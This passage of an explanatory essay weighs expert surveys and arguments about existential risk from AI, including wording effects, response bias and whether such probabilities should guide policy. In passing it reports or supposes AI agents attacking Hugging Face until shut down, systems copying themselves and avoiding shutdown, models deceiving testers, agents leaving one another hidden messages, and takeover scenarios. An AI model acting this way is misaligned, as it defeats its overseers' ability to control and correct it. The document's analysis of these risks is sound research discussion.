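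*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, defends a principle from risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Applied without limit, the principle leads to absurd results. Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with the story of a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. In a simple version, he asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow and save a quadrillion lives by magic. You are almost sure he is lying. But a one-in-a-trillion chance that he isn't is worth 1,000 lives on average, and he can promise more if you still hesitate.

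Most people would keep the wallet. One good reason is that nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from one a thousand times smaller, so the probability that decides the matter is arbitrary. A credence of 0.001% in extinction by AI partly shares this problem, because few people could say why they hadn't chosen 0.0001%, which would cut the benefit by a factor of ten. But neither the mugger nor Pascal's wager is an objection to acting on a 1% risk, if a credence that high can be justified. People insure their homes against fire, even though the chance of one in any given year is below 1%.

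### Harms that add up

The distraction argument and most replies to it treat present harms and extinction as separate problems. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions this separation. Under the usual *decisive* hypothesis, catastrophe comes from a sudden large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event it could once have survived causes an irrecoverable collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major effect.

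Her account borrows from the study of complex systems. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connections, grows through feedback and pushes the whole system past a threshold. In one of her examples of feedback, a government watches its citizens, they resist, it watches them more closely, and democratic institutions weaken. Her scenario for 2040 combines three problems that make one another harder to fix. Fakes have polluted public debate, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

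Harms that never threaten humanity directly could still raise the risk of collapse, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the world suffers a severe shock, such as a war or a pandemic, in one year out of ten. After each shock, a healthy society has a one in a thousand chance of permanent collapse, and a society that can no longer agree on facts or trust its institutions has a one in a hundred chance. Over fifty years, the risk of collapse is about 0.5% for the first society and 4.9% for the second. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse. A faked order from a president, for example, would be most dangerous during a nuclear crisis.

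The claim that the collapse would be permanent is the hardest part of the accumulative hypothesis to believe. Societies have recovered from plagues and world wars, and Kasirzadeh's scenario illustrates how a collapse could happen but doesn't show that one is likely. She also says that not all social risks have existential implications. A wrongful arrest is a serious injustice, but it probably contributes less to the collapse of civilisation than an attack on the power grid. Someone who accepted her view would still have to choose which present harms to prioritise, and might not choose those with the most victims today.

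Her view makes the common division between present harms and existential risks harder to maintain. In 2023 Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns weren't "existentially serious" in the way his were, but some of them might be if disruptions can accumulate.

### Remedies that serve both

Some sceptics argue that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as greed and carelessness, so curbing these would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty, and reply that people may need to study the catastrophic scenarios to find out which failings matter. For instance, a company that knew only about discrimination would be unlikely to check whether its AI agents were leaving one another messages.

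Even so, the two camps blame many of the same causes. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* includes competitive pressure and limited accountability among these, and says both camps believe technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. The camps can therefore support some of the same laws, including the independent audits and liability for damage already mentioned. Legal protection for whistleblowers also serves both, because it helps an employee who reports that a chatbot is encouraging self-harm as much as one who reports that safeguards were off during a dangerous test.

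A duty to report serious incidents has similar advantages, because regulators can't respond to accidents they never hear about. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice, which includes reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the code as non-binding.

Other remedies help with only one of the problems. Removing biased and abusive material from training data protects people now, but it may do nothing to stop a model from deceiving its testers. A ban on training larger models wouldn't affect an undressing app that already runs on a laptop. When a legislature has time for only one such measure, the two camps are competing for it.

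## What experts believe and how far their probabilities can be trusted

Senator Schumer got a range of answers when he asked experts for their P(doom), and large surveys haven't narrowed it. The typical AI researcher in the best-known survey says 5% or 10%, but some of the best forecasters say well under 1% and leading figures in AI safety say 25%. Hardly any researchers bring up extinction when they describe their worries in their own words.

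### Six surveys

Journalists most often quote figures from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project led by Katja Grace. In October 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that they asked about half of the respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high estimates. For example, if five people answered 0, 1, 5, 10 and 64%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16%.

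The team repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the same question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The researchers answered more than a year and a half before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

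Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London (UCL) published a larger survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025. Respondents described their concerns in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of what the others said, and can then revise their own. The study covered 24 kinds of risk and drew 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports some of the resulting probabilities.

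Two smaller groups are at the extremes. In February 2026 the people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, most of them prominent in AI safety, answered a questionnaire, and 59 let the organisers publish their answers. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 88 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, as well as experts on AI and other dangers.

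| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers (1,321 on this question) | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| UCL, 2025 | Over 4,000 AI researchers | Their concerns about AI, in their own words | 3% named existential risk as the main one |
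| Delphi study, 2026 | 272 experts on AI and its risks | Chance of mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030, for each risk | Highest: 21.5%, from AI with dangerous capabilities |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 people prominent in AI safety and related fields | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 88 superforecasters, plus experts | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts |

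### Why the results seem to conflict

The UCL result doesn't necessarily contradict the AI Impacts results, because the two teams asked different questions. People answering an open question mention what comes to mind first. After the 2008 American presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When interviewers read out a list, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% named it unprompted. Asking for a "main concern" also leaves out any others. A researcher who is sure that deepfakes will do damage and puts the probability of extinction at 5% could truthfully answer "deepfakes" to UCL and "5%" to AI Impacts.

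The answers to AI Impacts support this reading. In 2023 the team also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. It came first again in the 2024 round, with 83%, while fewer than half said the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals. The two teams' results therefore agree on what worries researchers most, and differ on whether a smaller worry shows up, which depends on whether the survey asks about it.

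The Delphi study's 21.5% can't be compared directly with the safety leaders' 25%, because the study counts losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that in 2005 without endangering humanity. The superforecasters estimated only the risk of extinction. If machines took over and kept people alive as permanent dependants, the answer to Karger's question would be "no" and the answer to Grace's would be "yes".

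AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, admits that nobody knows how the 5% divides between extinction and disempowerment. It adds that respondents' written comments sometimes mention other disasters, which is some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low. A newspaper that reports a 5% chance of extinction is therefore probably overstating what the researchers believe.

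Some polls are even vaguer. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 30.4% found it "very plausible" that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A person could describe either a 3% or a 60% chance as "very plausible".

### Who answers

Most people who spend their careers trying to prevent a catastrophe chose that work because they think the catastrophe is fairly likely. This explains much of the safety leaders' 25% estimate. They could still be right, since they have thought about the question longer than most people, but a poll of them can't show what AI researchers in general believe.

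AI Impacts has the opposite problem, since it wrote to nearly everybody and few replied (15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024). In 2023, 58% of respondents put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, only about half of all the researchers would hold that view, and the true median would be close to falling below 5%. If they were three times as likely to respond, the true share would be a little under a third. Self-selection could easily have inflated the median, but it would have to be extreme for only a small fringe of researchers to share the concern.

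There is some evidence that the bias is small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents got $50 for their time, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern. However, women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, though they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia also responded less often, and their estimates were higher, so their lower response rate would have lowered the result.

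The survey probably also underrepresents the people who build the most capable systems, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now publish less at the venues where the team finds researchers to invite. Paying respondents can't fix this gap. The UCL survey probably has a weaker selection process. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4% and criticizes the choice of whom to invite as not transparent, though AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey.

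Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take the 2023 survey. He objected that many questions were written from the point of view of people who already worry about existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would be built, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Not every researcher takes that for granted.

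AI Impacts' *FAQ* doesn't name Dietterich, but it answers this kind of complaint. Half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. The responses also support the organisation's case, because only one of the four questions about outcomes like extinction includes the assumption he disliked, and that question had the lowest mean, 9%. It also made people divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which seems to have lowered their estimates more than the assumption raised them.

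Dietterich's refusal is harder to answer than his objection, because it is an example of the bias that critics suspect. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited people who declined to take part to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to avoid the effects they expected such research to have, including drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Twelve people are far too few to show how common this motive is.

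### What a change of wording does

AI Impacts randomly assigned people different versions of the extinction question. One version covered catastrophe caused by any future AI advance, and another covered only catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI. The second can't be more probable than the first, because the first includes it. Yet the median answer was 5% for the broad version and 10% for the narrow one.

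The two groups' answers were closer than their medians of 5% and 10% suggest, since 47% of the first group and 51% of the second gave at least a 10% chance. People prefer round numbers, so few choose a figure between 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half give at least 10%. The median's doubling between 2023 and 2024 seems to reflect a similarly small shift in opinion. The mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, and across all versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%.

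Other effects of wording are harder to explain away. In 2023 researchers thought machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047. Other researchers, asked when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, gave 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years. The form of the question also mattered: people asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% put that point 17 years away, while people asked for the chance in particular years put it 34 years away.

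Karger and colleagues found the most extreme case among college graduates with no special knowledge of AI. They gave some of the graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This group put the risk of extinction by AI nearly a million times lower than those who answered in the usual way.

AI Impacts replies that researchers are used to numbers, and that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have presumably considered other unlikely dangers, also give somewhat higher figures than the rest. These are fair points against reading "5%" as "almost nothing". But a person whose answer changes a millionfold with the format may not have had a definite probability in mind before being asked,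 and the same could be true, to a lesser degree, of many researchers.

Grace and colleagues accept that such effects are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. They also note that the average of many poor guesses can be quite good, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. That works when the errors are independent, so that high guesses cancel low ones. But the wording of a question pushes everybody's answers in the same direction, so asking more people doesn't remove its effect.

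### What the experts disagree about

In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the probability at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania writes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that here the experts can't agree on anything.

Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about particular concepts and arguments to find a pattern in their disagreement. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and others saw it as an agent that may escape control. These clusters correspond roughly to the positions of Narayanan and Kapoor and of Yudkowsky. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were the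 least familiar with such ideas.

The sceptics may know little about the argument because they doubt it, since people who find a danger implausible seldom study it. Some might worry more if they read more, but some of the sharpest critics, such as Thorstad, know instrumental convergence very well. Field's result does make a head count of experts less informative, because a researcher's doubt isn't evidence that an argument fails if the researcher has never met it. To find out whether ignorance causes the doubt, somebody would have to explain the concepts to a random half of a group of experts and see whether their estimates changed.

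In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, half of them concerned and half sceptical. The concerned were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and trying to work out why they disagreed. Over that time, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

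So ignorance of the other side's arguments can't explain much of that disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years can't explain much of it either, since the two groups had similar views of what would happen by 2030. They disagreed about the decades after that, and about broader matters such as how fast the world usually changes and how hard it would be to kill everybody.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was METR, or a similar evaluator, finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned would worry less if it didn't. But the participants expected that learning the outcome would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the two groups by only about one point.

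There is a mathematical reason why sceptics can't expect to be moved much. If someone's beliefs are consistent, her estimate today is the average of the estimates she might hold later:

estimate now = P(event) × estimate if it happens + P(no event) × estimate if it doesn't

Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and thinks some alarming event has a 10% chance of happening. If it happened, she could raise her estimate to at most 1.2%, because a 10% chance of a 1.2% risk already accounts for the full 0.12%. For her estimate to rise to 12%, she would have to have given the event at most a 1% chance. A consistent sceptic must therefore either be nearly certain that alarming evidence won't appear or expect to stay sceptical if it does.

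The attack on Hugging Face matched part of this description, but OpenAI was still able to shut its agents down, so the event as a whole hasn't happened.

When evidence does arrive, people can also read it in opposite ways. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters estimated when governments would restrict the release of AI models. Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model. Forecasters who expected early restrictions took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected late ones argued that governments have less need to act if companies restrain themselves.

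In the 2024 study, the sceptics put the chance of severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned put it at 40%. "Severe harm" included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. These estimates are close, although the two groups differed more than a hundredfold on a narrower outcome over a much shorter period. Twenty-two people aren't a representative sample, but the result suggests that many experts who say 0.1% and 20% disagree mainly about how soon harm might come and whether it would mean literal extinction, and much less about whether AI could go badly.

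### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In July 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They considered the possible grounds for a probability and concluded that these estimates have none of them.

An insurer can price a driver's policy because millions of similar drivers have already had, or avoided, accidents. Superintelligence has no such record, so any estimate of its danger depends on which *reference class*, or group of past cases, we compare it with. It looks almost harmless next to earlier inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, but very dangerous if we compare it with the arrival of human beings among the other large animals.

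Astronomers can estimate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit Earth without a reference class, because they have a theory of how it moves and can measure its position. There is no accepted theory for calculating the chance of a takeover from facts about an AI system. Carlsmith's calculation has the form of such a theory, but he had to use his own judgement to estimate the probability of each premise.

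People can reasonably trust the judgement of a forecaster who can't explain her methods if her past forecasts were good. But ordinary scoring hardly registers skill at judging very small probabilities, so a forecaster could win tournaments for years while overstating the probability of every remote danger ten-thousandfold. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. If an event doesn't occur, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.0001, and one who gave it one in a million scores practically zero. Giving the same event 51% instead of 50% raises the score by about 0.01, which is roughly a hundred times that difference.

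A forecaster's 1% estimates can be tested if she makes enough of them. If she gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and her figure is right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them occurs, so a run of 300 without one would suggest that her figure is too high. Estimates of extinction can't be tested this way, because there aren't 300 independent chances of extinction and nobody would be left to record one if it happened.

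Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI's capabilities. In 2022 the institute's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The researchers who answered Grace's team in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems, but the theorems came first. Errors like these are a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that superintelligence is far away. They are much weaker evidence of what it would do, and the institute found that participants with better short-term forecasts didn't give noticeably higher or lower probabilities of extinction.

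Repetition can also give numbers authority. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to Grace's extinction question. The 10% in the title matches the median of the latest survey, but Kauk warns that the models' answers probably reflect published polls and choices their developers made in training. People also repeat figures, sometimes inaccurately. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports Hubinger's ten-year estimate correctly in the body, but its summary attributes the estimate to Anthropic's "researchers" rather than to Hubinger alone and changes the period to "this decade", which leaves about four years.

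Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By that standard, a government that stops a company from releasing its model must give the company a better reason than someone's hunch.

The standard reply is that nobody can avoid estimating. AI Impacts' *FAQ* calls policy decisions bets on guesses about the future. A government that lets companies build whatever they like is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were too small to matter, and it has no reference class or theory to support that guess either. Hinton seems to have had a similar point in mind, since he called Hubinger's figure not unreasonable while also saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence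 Could Kill Humans*.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of a reliable number as grounds for doing nothing, but it doesn't make the numbers reliable. A government can often act on a rough range. Suppose that mandatory safety tests are justified if the danger is above 0.5%, and a ban on new models only if it is above 20%. An official who believes the truth lies between 1% and 15% should require the tests and reject the ban, and finding out whether the figure was 3% or 12% wouldn't change her decision. One of Hanania's readers makes the same point about 2% and 17%. But the estimates in these surveys run from 0.01% to 30%, which is too wide a range to settle either question. The official then has to decide whose arguments are better, and averaging their numbers won't tell her that.

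Low estimates need care because most of these surveys ask what *will* happen, including whatever people do to prevent it. Another of Hanania's readers suspects that some optimists expect governments to ban or tightly control the technology. An engineer may forecast very few deaths at a level crossing because it has barriers, but her forecast would not be a reason to remove them. A more useful survey would ask for two probabilities, one if governments regulate and one if they don't.

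Narayanan and Kapoor favour research and resilience, so they don't treat the danger as zero. But they still face the official's problem, even though they decline to give a number. Resilience without restriction is the right policy only if the danger is too small to justify restriction, or if restriction wouldn't reduce it. They argue that restriction wouldn't reduce the danger. On whether the danger is too small, they rely on the principle that people who want to limit others' freedom have to prove their case. Someone who thinks the companies are endangering everybody will say that the companies have to prove theirs.
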